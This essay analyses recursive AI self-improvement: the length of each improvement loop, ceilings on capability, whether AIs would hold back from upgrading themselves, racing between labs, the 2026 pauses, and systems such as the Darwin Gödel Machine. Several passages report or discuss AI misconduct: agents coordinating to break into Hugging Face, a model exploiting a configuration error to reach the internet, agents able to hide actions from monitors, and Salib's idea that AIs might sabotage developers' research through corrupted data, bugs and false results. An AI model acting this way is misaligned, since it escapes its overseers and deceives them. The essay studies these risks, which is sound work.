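AI can improve itself through several loops, and their rounds differ in length by a factor of many millions. The table combines Ord's estimates with one from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that hardware manufacturing and construction take years.

| What the AI improves | Typical length of a round |
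|---|---|
| Its scaffold (the program that gives a model its instructions and tools) | seconds |
| Pretraining (the long first stage of training) for the next model | months |
| Computing hardware | years |
| A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips | decades |

Rounds of scaffold improvement are already so short that their length hardly limits growth. But Ord expects this loop to run out of improvements quickly, because the model inside the scaffold stays the same. A fast loop can lead to lasting acceleration only if the slower loops keep producing advances it can build on.

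Pretraining is the most important case for an explosion that relies on software. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. Suppose a round takes nine months of research and three months of training. If AI makes the research 100 times as fast, the round shrinks from twelve months to just over three, and speeding up the research further would save at most another three days.

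To go further, the machine has to shorten the training itself. More efficient methods would let it reach a given capability with less training, and it could improve one model repeatedly after pretraining instead of starting again each time. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities but say it is unclear how far either can go. Developers might also use any time saved to train a larger model, in which case training would take just as long.

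Extra computers can shorten training only up to a point, because some of the calculations in a training run must wait for the results of earlier ones (Trammell 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). More computers let a company run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can speed up the chain of calculations within each one.

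Research has a similar limit. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find changes, then make them, then test them. Trammell therefore adds a factor to the usual growth models, the technology for dividing up research and combining the results. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the standard prediction of an explosion stands. If it improves more slowly, but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, the explosion comes later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate but doesn't keep raising it. Trammell says researchers have barely studied which of these cases is right.

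The hardware loops are the hardest to shorten, because people or robots have to put up buildings and install machines. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* predicts that AI will automate the software loop first and chip production last. If so, the software loop, which has the shortest rounds, will also start first.

### Ceilings on capability

A minimum length for each round limits only how fast capability can rise. The climb stops only when the system runs out of improvements or of something it needs to make them. Chan and colleagues, who think an explosion is possible, accept that returns must eventually fall below the level that sustains acceleration, because computation has physical limits. They don't know how much progress could happen before then.

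Ord lists several limits on self-improvement, some much lower than others. Even an ideal reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't win a game from a hopeless position. Energy sets a lower limit, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best program for the same hardware. Improvement could also stop well before any of these limits because of some weakness in the AI that began it.

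Data may be the first limit on improvement. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of AI progress. In mathematics and programming, a model can instead learn from its own attempts at problems, which a program checks. AI research partly fits this pattern, because an AI can test a change to its own training. But in a subject such as biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment, so the same system could stop improving in one field while it was still improving in another.

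Shortages of power and computers can limit progress for years at a time. In Burtsev's illustration, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computation as general human-level AI, and the supply grows at a continuous rate of 25 per cent a year. Suppose the software takes about 12 years to advance from one to the other. If the world starts with eight times the computation that human-level AI needs, the supply reaches the required level after about 10 years and causes no delay. If it starts with only twice as much, the supply takes nearly 16 years, so the software is finished almost four years before there is enough hardware to run it.

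In Burtsev's model, progress becomes harder as a system uses up the ideas within one approach to AI, and close to the ceiling improvements no longer amplify one another. The ceiling need not be permanent, because a scientific breakthrough can raise it and start another period of amplification. Capability would then rise in steps, so a long plateau wouldn't prove that the climb was over.

### The whole climb

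If growth slows as it nears a ceiling, the full curve is shaped like an S. Ord thinks it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through the following phases:

1. Capability grows exponentially at the pace of human researchers.
2. AI takes over more of the research, generation times shrink and growth accelerates.
3. Generation times reach their minimum, and capability grows exponentially again, but much faster.
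4. Capability nears a ceiling and levels off.

To illustrate these phases with numbers, suppose the doubling machine with a one-month minimum can reach at most a million times its starting speed, and each round's gain shrinks in proportion to the fraction of that limit it has already reached.

| Phase | Months | Speed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds get shorter | 0 to 46.5 | 32 times |
| Rounds stay at one month | 46.5 to 58.5 | about 123,000 times |
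| Ceiling slows growth | 58.5 to 63.5 | about 985,000 times |

The accelerating phase lasts nearly four years but accounts for only the first 32-fold increase. Most of the rise happens in the following year, when the percentage growth rate is almost constant, so the end of acceleration does not mean the danger has passed.

As in the logistic equation, the plateau is a stable equilibrium. An intelligence explosion and a stable level of intelligence are therefore compatible here, because the explosion ends at that stable level.

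Systems with the same ceiling can take very different amounts of time to reach it. Burtsev compares scenarios that share a ceiling but differ in how strongly AI feeds back into AI research. Going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 72 years without feedback, about 12 years with moderate feedback, and less than six months with the strongest. He chose these feedback strengths to show the range of possible behaviour, since nobody has measured the real strength.

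### Stopping short of the extreme

How high the limit on self-improvement is matters more than whether there is one. An early version of this argument appears in *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, a post from about 2010 on the forum LessWrong, where "FOOM" was slang for sudden, runaway self-improvement. The post imagines supercomputers that perform 10^20 operations a second and a very ambitious project that needs 10^36. An AI that hit a hard limit at 10^25 could never carry out the project. But it would be 100,000 times as fast as its rivals had been at the start, and the post suggests that it might take over cars, satellites and factories by hacking their computers, or manipulate political leaders.

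The post says its figures are probably wrong by many orders of magnitude, but its argument requires only that the capability needed for dominance be below the ceiling. The post doesn't show this, and it says better computer security might protect human control. Chan and colleagues describe a recent incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be working separately on security tests, coordinated and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This gives the argument limited support, because the agents were nowhere near any physical limit, but breaking into one company is far short of dominating a society.

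One reader of the post suggested that progress might slow near the human level because AI developers can copy solutions from nature up to that point but have no example to follow beyond it. Another reader replied that people have already begun to go beyond nature's example by noticing and correcting biases in human thinking. Today's AI also copies nature only loosely, because models learn to solve many problems by trial and error. Losing nature's example might slow progress, but it is no reason to expect progress to stop completely.

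Ord adds that even a modest change in pace could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it again, each year would bring ten years of progress at the old rate. Companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new capability, even though the curve would keep the same shape.

### Singularities that come from the measure

Some measures of capability reach infinity when nothing dramatic has happened. Ord's example is the average time a system works between mistakes. Suppose an AI's success rate on a set of tasks rises by 10 percentage points a month:

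| Month | Tasks it gets right | Average number of tasks per mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 60% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 70% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 80% | 5 |
| 4 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

The middle and right-hand columns describe the same AI, although the middle one is a straight line and the right-hand one has a singularity, where it goes to infinity. Physicists call this kind of infinity a coordinate singularity, because it disappears when they measure the same thing differently.

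Ord applies the warning to a widely used measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI completes about half the time. If this figure became infinite, it would mean that the AI could reliably do the kinds of task in METR's tests at any length. The tests don't measure whether an AI can learn from a few examples or have original ideas, so it might still be unable to do either.

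Changing the scale can also make growth look faster or slower without creating or removing a singularity. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual chess rating system. But Elo is logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains a steady 100 points a year therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent by 78 per cent a year, which is exponential growth. But if the odds became infinite at some date, the rating would too, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

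A singularity on one measure can disappear on another that covers more abilities. An AI with infinitely efficient software could do unlimited computation on a fixed set of computers. Ord points out that it might still do badly at work that nobody can reliably score, because training would have little to optimize. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how a measure of software quality should weigh greater efficiency against new abilities. Until researchers agree on that, the same progress could count as an explosion on one measure and a plateau on another.

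## Reasons to hold back, and pressure from rivals

An AI might decline to improve itself even if the returns were good and nothing prevented it. In the examples so far, an upgraded machine keeps working on the same queue. If an upgrade could change the machine's goal, the best share of computation to spend on improvement may be zero.

With 100 days left, the machine finishes 104,500 jobs if it makes the five-day, 10 per cent upgrade and 100,000 if it doesn't. If the upgraded machine has a 5 per cent chance of abandoning the queue for something else, the expected total with the upgrade falls to 99,275 jobs, so the machine should decline. The upgrade is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 4.3 per cent.

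### Why an AI might not trust its successor

The law professor Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. He uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act. He starts from the standard argument that advanced AI threatens people. A very capable system could have almost any goal, and nearly every goal gives it a reason to gather resources and prevent anyone from switching it off. Nobody knows how to reliably give it the goal its makers intend (the alignment problem). Salib argues that this applies equally when the maker is an AI.

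Suppose an AI that makes paperclips builds a more capable AI to collect steel. The new AI may take apart the old one's hardware for its steel, and the old one may be unable to stop it. Giving the new AI the same goal may not help. If training rewarded the old AI only for paperclips it made itself, a copy of that rule will reward the new AI only for its own paperclips, and the two will compete for metal.

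The old AI could instead tie both systems to a single shared reward, or retrain itself and build no successor. Salib argues that both options fail too, because an AI often learns a different goal from the one its training rewards. In one experiment, an AI earned reward for opening chests, and each chest required a key. There were more chests than keys during training, so every key it picked up helped it earn more reward. When researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

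A paperclip AI may similarly have learned to value bending metal. If retraining taught it to cast paperclips instead, it would make more of them, but the result would be a failure by the original AI's standards. The original AI couldn't simply copy its real goal into the retrained version either, because that goal is spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to read.

### Whether an AI would see the danger

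This risk won't deter an AI that doesn't recognise it, or one that can align its successors. Salib therefore asks in what order AIs will gain three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the risk, and aligning the improved versions.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Salib's first estimate of the danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| See the risk, improve, align | waits until it can align a successor | low |
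| See the risk, align, improve | waits until it can do both | low |
| Improve, see the risk, align | improves for a while, then waits | moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | improves without stopping | high |
| Align first, then the others in either order | improves as soon as it can | high |

He expects the order in the top row because he thinks easier abilities will come first. To see the risk, an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a better version might have different ones. To improve itself, it also needs expert knowledge of machine learning. Alignment is harder still, since there seem to be many ways to build a more capable AI and few that preserve its goal. Human abilities show the same pattern. Most people can follow the argument about risk, a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and no one has solved alignment.

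Salib adds that the dangerous rows would be likely only if alignment were easier than he thinks, and that people would then probably solve it too. He predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability until someone solves alignment, "at least if AIs have their way".

The ranking is plausible for an AI that improves itself deliberately. It is less convincing for a system that tries many changes and keeps whichever scores best, because such a system doesn't need to understand its own goals. Salib replies that such trial and error would work less reliably than deliberate research. He also leaves out narrow tools that people use to improve AI, although he considers them a serious danger.

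### Gans's model of self-restraint

The economist Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, had earlier reached a narrower conclusion with a formal model in which anyone can take all the resources of anyone less powerful. A paperclip AI starts with no power. It will end up taking everything if it can gain power by itself and each extra unit of power brings in more resources than it requires.

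Gans also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on another AI with a specialised goal, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. This gives the paperclip AI a control problem of its own. The specialist would have different interests, want more resources than its creator could spare, and become the more powerful of the two. Once switched on, it would take everything and make no paperclips. The paperclip AI can still make some without it, so it leaves the specialist off.

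This restraint applies to power rather than intelligence. The paperclip AI still switches on research specialists, because they can't seize anything and it can always withhold resources from them. The improvement share in Gans's model is therefore above zero, and the AI's technology keeps getting better.

Gans considers two ways the paperclip AI might avoid this problem. The first is to give the power specialist the goal of handing over whatever it gathers. Gans argues that the specialist could never be certain its job was finished, and because being switched off is irreversible, it would keep gathering power in case it needed more. The second is for one AI to improve itself while keeping its original goal. Gans says his paper can't settle whether that is possible, and that if it is, the danger of a takeover returns. Salib's argument also applies here, since he thinks an AI that retrains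 itself runs much the same risk as one that builds a successor.

### Upgrades that leave the goal alone

Many improvements carry little risk of this kind. If a new version of a component gives the same output in less time, the machine can install it without changing what it values. It can also add memory or look things up in a better dictionary. Salib accepts that faster hardware is a fairly safe improvement, but notes that an AI might have to build a chip factory to get it, which people would probably notice. He also suggests that a mind running much faster might come to want different things.

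The dispute then depends on how much an AI can improve itself safely. Changes to a model's scaffold are among the least likely to disturb its goal, but Ord expects them to run out quickly, so an AI that refused all retraining might reach its limit early.

Copying is another way to do more work without retraining. Exact copies have the same goal, but if that goal is "finish as many jobs as I can", the copies would compete for jobs. The machine could limit this by deleting each copy when it finishes its task. Keeping a backup of the old version also helps, provided that something other than the new version decides whether to restore it, because a new version with a new goal would have no reason to do so.

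### Goals that are easy to pass on

An AI with a simple goal, such as maximising a count of finished jobs, might be able to check a successor more easily than an AI that cared about human welfare could. Fear of successors would then restrain the AIs that people had most reason to trust and leave the others free to improve. Salib's point about hidden goals weakens this objection for today's models, because a goal that people can state in a few words may still be hard to find in a model's weights. The point doesn't apply to a program like the Gödel machine, whose goal is written out as an axiom.

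An AI may also not care which version does the work. If its goal is only that the queue gets cleared, it loses nothing when a successor takes over. Salib thinks most AIs will instead have goals that refer to themselves, because training usually rewards a system for what it does, not for what happens elsewhere. This is a reasonable guess, but he offers no measurements to support it.

### How much risk is worth taking

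Even an AI that distrusts its successors may have reason to build one. Suppose a five-day redesign would make the machine ten times as fast. It would then finish 950,000 jobs in its 100 days instead of 100,000, so it should go ahead unless the chance of losing its goal is above 89 per cent. Distrust of a successor is therefore a much stronger reason to refuse small, risky upgrades than large ones.

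This result depends on valuing every extra job equally. A machine whose only goal is to finish 100,000 jobs in 100 days can already do that, so it gains nothing from being faster and should refuse any risk.

The risk that an upgrade changes the machine's goal can produce an equilibrium if it rises with capability. Suppose the machine has plenty of time and can keep making upgrades of 10 per cent. Each upgrade is worth making if the chance of losing the goal is below 9.1 per cent. If that chance starts at 1 per cent and grows in proportion to capability, the machine stops after 24 upgrades, at just under ten times its original capability. There is a 60 per cent chance that one of those upgrades has changed its goal. A machine that maximises its expected output still makes them, because the average result is about four times as good as never improving. If the chance stayed at 1 per cent per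 upgrade, this risk would never give the machine a reason to stop.

Refusing an upgrade is also less attractive when somebody else may replace the machine. Suppose that if it declines the 10 per cent upgrade, there is a 20 per cent chance that its owners will immediately replace it with a system that has another goal. Declining is then worth only 80,000 jobs on average, and the highest risk the machine should accept in upgrading rises from 4.3 to 23 per cent.

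### When developers make the decision

Developers can improve an AI even if it doesn't want them to. Salib recognises this and suggests that AIs might resist by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or producing false results that lead to dead ends. He thinks AIs could also cooperate more easily than people can, because there may be few of them at first and they might be able to inspect each other's code. They would have to understand that code, which may be as hard as reading a goal from the weights.

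Progress in 2026 doesn't look like the plateau Salib predicted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation. This isn't a fair test of Salib's prediction, because people direct the research and no AI has been free to choose whether to do it. For now, the improvement share depends on what developers want.

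### Two rivals

A developer that would prefer to put a low share of its computation into improvement may still choose a high share if it has a rival. In an invented example, two developers compete for customers worth 100 units of income a month, and each puts either 10 per cent (low) or 50 per cent (high) of its computation into improvement. If they choose the same share, each gets half of the income. If only one chooses the high share, it takes 30 units from the other because its models are better. Each developer that chooses the high share also causes 15 units of expected damage to itself and 15 to its rival, through accidents and misuse.

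| | B chooses a low share | B chooses a high share |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses a low share** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 5, B gets 65 |
| **A chooses a high share** | A gets 65, B gets 5 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

Whatever B does, A gains 15 by choosing the high share, and the same is true for B. Both therefore choose it and get 20 each, although each would have got 50 if both had held back. The outcome is stable because a developer that cut its share alone would fall from 20 to 5 and soon raise it again. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and in July Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading AI companies.

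Each developer does better with a high share because it takes 30 units from its rival and suffers only 15 units of damage. If the damage to each developer were more than 30 units, both would hold back without any agreement. Neither counts damage to everyone else, so both could choose a high share even if the rest of society lost far more than the developers gained.

Salib suggests that AI development may instead resemble a stag hunt, a game in which holding back is the best choice if the other side does the same. Suppose a developer that improves alone gains only 10 units of income, perhaps because some customers distrust it, while its rival still loses 30. Improving alone then gives 45, less than the 50 from mutual restraint. It is now stable for both to choose low shares or for both to choose high ones. Each developer should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 75 per cent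 likely to do the same.

### Repetition and verification

The original table changes if the developers face the same choice every month. Suppose each holds back until it discovers the other cheating, then chooses the high share from then on. A developer that cheats gets 65 a month until its rival notices and 20 a month afterwards, compared with a steady 50 if both keep holding back. If each developer values next month's result at 90 per cent of this month's, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than ten months.

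Faster progress makes restraint harder to maintain. If the race might soon be over, the developers may value next month's result at only 60 per cent of this month's, and cheating is then worthwhile if it stays hidden for more than two months. If a short burst of improvement could give one developer a permanent lead, the threat of retaliation would not deter cheating. An agreement that worked while the rounds of self-improvement were long could therefore fail as they get shorter.

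Verification exposes cheating sooner, but it isn't enough by itself. In a single round of the original game, a developer certain that its rival was holding back would still gain 15 by choosing the high share. Verification works if it triggers a penalty larger than 15, or if each side commits to hold back only when the other verifiably does the same. With that commitment, the only possible outcomes are 50 each and 20 each, so both prefer restraint. Lawfare describes a conditional promise of this kind from Anthropic, which expects to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do so.

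The benefit of an agreement also depends on r. In the earlier example with r = 1.5, cutting a constant share from 50 to 10 per cent only postpones the explosion, from month 8 to month 40.

### OpenAI's pauses

Developers held back some improvement work several times in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said July's Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause training, and that developers might have to pace their progress to give society time to prepare. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety.

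The August restrictions probably reduced OpenAI's improvement share much less than the word "pause" suggests, because most of the compute they freed went to work on other models. In the thousand-computer machine, this would be like the module switching from one upgrade to others.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and repaired the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This fits the idea of a stable high share, since an outside shock lowered improvement work and the company restored it within two weeks. It is weak evidence, though, because OpenAI paused to fix particular faults and had fixed those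 it found by the time it resumed.

### The employees' letter

In late July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on the automation of AI research. Fortune (2026) names Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, which is the problem in the table. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but it doesn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

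The letter shows that many people inside these companies saw a gap between the pace set by competition and the pace they might choose together. It can't show how much any company would give up to close that gap. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

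### Anthropic's partial pause

On 30 November, Anthropic went further than its earlier promises by announcing several voluntary limits. Amodei (2026) set them out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company put off pretraining its next model until at least January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay.

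The pause is partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than a hundred other employees are to follow. These moves may reduce work on capabilities more than the delay does, but Anthropic hasn't said how its allocation of compute has changed.

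Anthropic's main rivals didn't wait for it. In late November, Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported new models from OpenAI and a well-received one from Google. These models must have been in development for some time, so they don't show how either company would respond to the delay.

The delay may also hurt Anthropic less than the table suggests. The company had sold shares to the public on 19 November, and its share price rose 16 per cent on the day Amodei published the essay. Other news that day could explain the rise, including Anthropic's addition to a widely followed share index. But the journalist Reed Albergotti has argued that a slowdown suits AI companies, because each new model is more expensive than the last and slower spending makes it easier for investors to see a path to profit. If he is right, the gain from improving alone is smaller than it looks, and the companies may be in a situation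 closer to a stag hunt.

### A speed limit on improvement

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. Amodei suggests that legislation start with a delay of 60 to 90 days, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A government agency could extend the delay, and safety work would be exempt.

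The wait affects generation time rather than the improvement share. Suppose AI has cut a round of improvement to just over three months, nearly all of it spent on training. A 14-day wait would lengthen the round by at most 15 per cent, while a 90-day wait could nearly double it. The real effect would be smaller, because older models can continue the research during the wait.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of full recursive self-improvement and dangerous levels of capability. Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so by this reckoning the present rule provides at most a quarter of the one year.

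In theory, even a short fixed wait rules out singular growth if it covers every improvement. Anthropic's rule covers only new frontier models, so a better scaffold for an existing model could still speed up research immediately.

### Who would enforce restraint

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Amodei within hours. They proposed capping how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raising the cap as safety methods improve. The cap would limit the level of capability, whereas Amodei's waiting period would limit its growth. Amodei also wants the law to block models above certain capability thresholds if safety hasn't kept up. Neither company proposes a limit on the share of compute that goes to improvement.

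A cap needs a measure of capability that rivals can check. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the Chinese version of the same article, reports that OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki admits that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes comparison difficult. Amodei relies more on independent evaluators who would work inside each company with an employee's access.

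Evaluators already have some access at OpenAI, and their findings show why verification is hard. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't confirmed this.

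Companies may also break the law if they agree to slow down, because competition law forbids many agreements between rivals. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of an investigation may deter cooperation on safety even when the public would benefit. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

Legislation would avoid this problem and could supply the penalty missing from the table. Amodei wants Congress to make the limits compulsory, while Altman and Brockman's statement leaves open what government should do and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would go further and ban superintelligent AI. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of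 Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if the industry slowed down, disagrees that it needs to slow down at all.

American law can't bind developers in other countries, and no international body can fine a country for spending a high share of its computation on improving AI. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on agreements to limit nuclear missiles. Scientific American found that the proposal lacked specifics. By the end of November, the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline may help each side learn of the other's accidents, but it doesn't let either check how much computation the other spends on improvement.

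## What self-improving systems and AI companies have measured

The effect of a pause or a speed limit depends on how fast AI would otherwise improve itself. Some evidence about that speed now comes from small programs that rewrite their own code and from companies that use AI to build their next models.

### Programs that ran out of improvements

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, from around 1980, was the best-known early program that worked on its own methods. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb for choosing what to try next, some of which could create or change others. It made progress for a while and then stalled, like the other programs Hall describes.

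A self-optimizing compiler shows how self-improvement can level off. A compiler translates a programmer's code into a form that a computer can run, and an optimizing compiler also makes that code run faster. Because a compiler is itself a program, it can process its own code. In Yampolskiy's hypothetical example, the first pass makes the compiler 20 per cent faster, the second adds 3 per cent, and a few more passes add nothing. The compiler ends up about 24 per cent faster than it started and doesn't improve further.

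The gains disappear because an optimizing compiler must not change what a program does. After optimizing itself once, the compiler runs faster, but it looks for the same kinds of improvement as before and has already made most of them.

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) models a system that becomes better at finding improvements. The system chooses from a finite set of programs. Each program proposes another at random, with its own fixed probabilities, and the proposed program takes over if it has a lower score. A program's score is the expected number of steps from it to the best program in the set. For example, a program that proposes the best one three times out of four, and otherwise makes no progress, has a score of 4/3.

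In simulations, squaring the number of programs only roughly doubled the number of steps. With about a million programs, all 100 runs ended at the best program, so this system also reaches a limit, though it gets there quickly. But calculating the scores in advance took longer than checking every program in the set. Wang suggested giving each program a design task and scoring it on the result, which would take less computation.

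### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that works much like this. It replaces the proofs in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests, because in practice nobody can prove that a change to a modern AI system will help. The system lets a coding agent improve itself by editing its own scaffold, the program around the language model. Because this editing is a coding task, Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores higher on coding tests is also better at improving itself.

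Each round has four steps:

1. A selection rule picks an earlier version of the agent from an archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that this version failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The chosen version writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a new version.
4. The new version attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts more tasks, up to 200 for the strongest versions.

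The selection rule favours versions that score well and have few working offspring. For example, a version that solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.1, while one that solves 40 per cent and has none gets 0.27 and is more likely to be picked. This makes the search less likely to get stuck. The best version on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real software projects, had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

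The machine ran for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, which took about two weeks, and for another 80 on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. It had no other work to do, so its improvement share was effectively 1. The table compares it with versions that lacked one of its features.

| Experiment | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full machine | 50% | 38% |
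| Starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Always change the best version so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| Always change the latest version | 23% | 14% |

The best evidence about recursion comes from the comparison with an improver that never changed. When the starting agent made every change, the SWE-bench score rose by 19 points, and progress soon tapered off. When improved agents made the changes, it rose by 30, so a little over a third of that gain came from improving the improver. Changes also broke the agent less often in the full machine, where 51 per cent of new versions could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the starting agent made every change.

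These results are encouraging but not very precise. A score near 50 per cent on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the best of many versions probably owes some of its score to luck. On the full Polyglot test, the best agent scored 30.7 per cent, well below its 38 per cent on the smaller set that the machine had used. Zhang and colleagues repeated the Polyglot experiment three times and got similar scores, but they report no repeats for SWE-bench.

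The machine learned to edit part of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Some of these changes also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, the improved agent solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the starting agent. On Polyglot, however, applying improvements found with OpenAI's o3-mini to two Claude models raised their scores by only about one point.

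The machine couldn't change its language models' weights, the tests, the archive, the selection rule or the separate model that proposed improvements. It therefore had no control over how it divided its effort. The best SWE-bench agent roughly matched the best open-source human-designed agent, but not the best closed-source ones. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agent would have kept improving in a longer run, and say the underlying model limits what it can achieve. This fits Ord's expectation that improvements to a scaffold will run out while the model inside it stays the same.

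### Successors that look further ahead

The Darwin Gödel Machine rates a version mainly by its own score, although a version that codes well may produce weak descendants. A survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates a version by how well all its descendants do. Suppose one version solves 45 per cent of tasks and its descendants do no better, while another solves 40 per cent and its descendants reach 52. A search guided by the versions' own scores would favour the first, whereas one guided by their descendants' scores would favour the second. Rating versions by their descendants is closer to Wang's score, which also depends on what a program leads to.

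Another successor, Live-SWE-agent, changes its own scaffold, especially its tools, while solving a software problem, so improvement and work compete for the same running time, as they do in the thousand-computer machine. A new tool is worth making only if it saves more time than it takes to build. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continues this line of research with coding agents that improve through "comparative evolution".

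### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves other programs, not its own code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) present it in *AlphaEvolve* as an agent for working on scientific problems and improving computing infrastructure. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains the procedure. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. Language models propose changes, the evaluator scores the results, and the best correct programs go into a database that supplies the starting points for the next proposals. The search also keeps some variety in the database so that one early success doesn't displace all the other programs.

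According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), AlphaEvolve can change the program but not the scoring function that the user supplies. This prevents a program from raising its score by rewriting the test, although it may still exploit a weakness in the test.

AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models and has helped to train them, which creates a feedback loop. Google Cloud says AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of Gemini's code by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The company also says AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources.

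The two figures for Gemini show how quickly such a loop can weaken. If a 23 per cent speed-up saves 1 per cent of the total, that piece of code took only about 5 per cent of training time, so even making it instant would shorten training by only about 5 per cent. To halve the training time, AlphaEvolve would need 69 rounds, each finding a new improvement that cuts it by 1 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI research to have "growth spurts" because AI can improve some parts of the process before others. Suppose half the computation in a training run goes to a step that AI can improve and half to a step that it can't. Efficiency may rise quickly at first, but even if the first step no longer needed any computation, overall efficiency would only double. A step may also be close to its own limit. Code that already runs at half the hardware's maximum speed can only become twice as fast.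 In either case, growth slows until AI learns to improve other parts of the process.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues say in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) that systems like AlphaEvolve quickly plateau in complex fields because they rely on what their language models already know. They offer a rival system that searches outside sources for ideas, so they have some reason to stress this weakness. But Cunningham and colleagues also say that researchers have widely, if informally, observed diminishing returns when AI optimizes algorithms by itself.

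### How strong the loop must be

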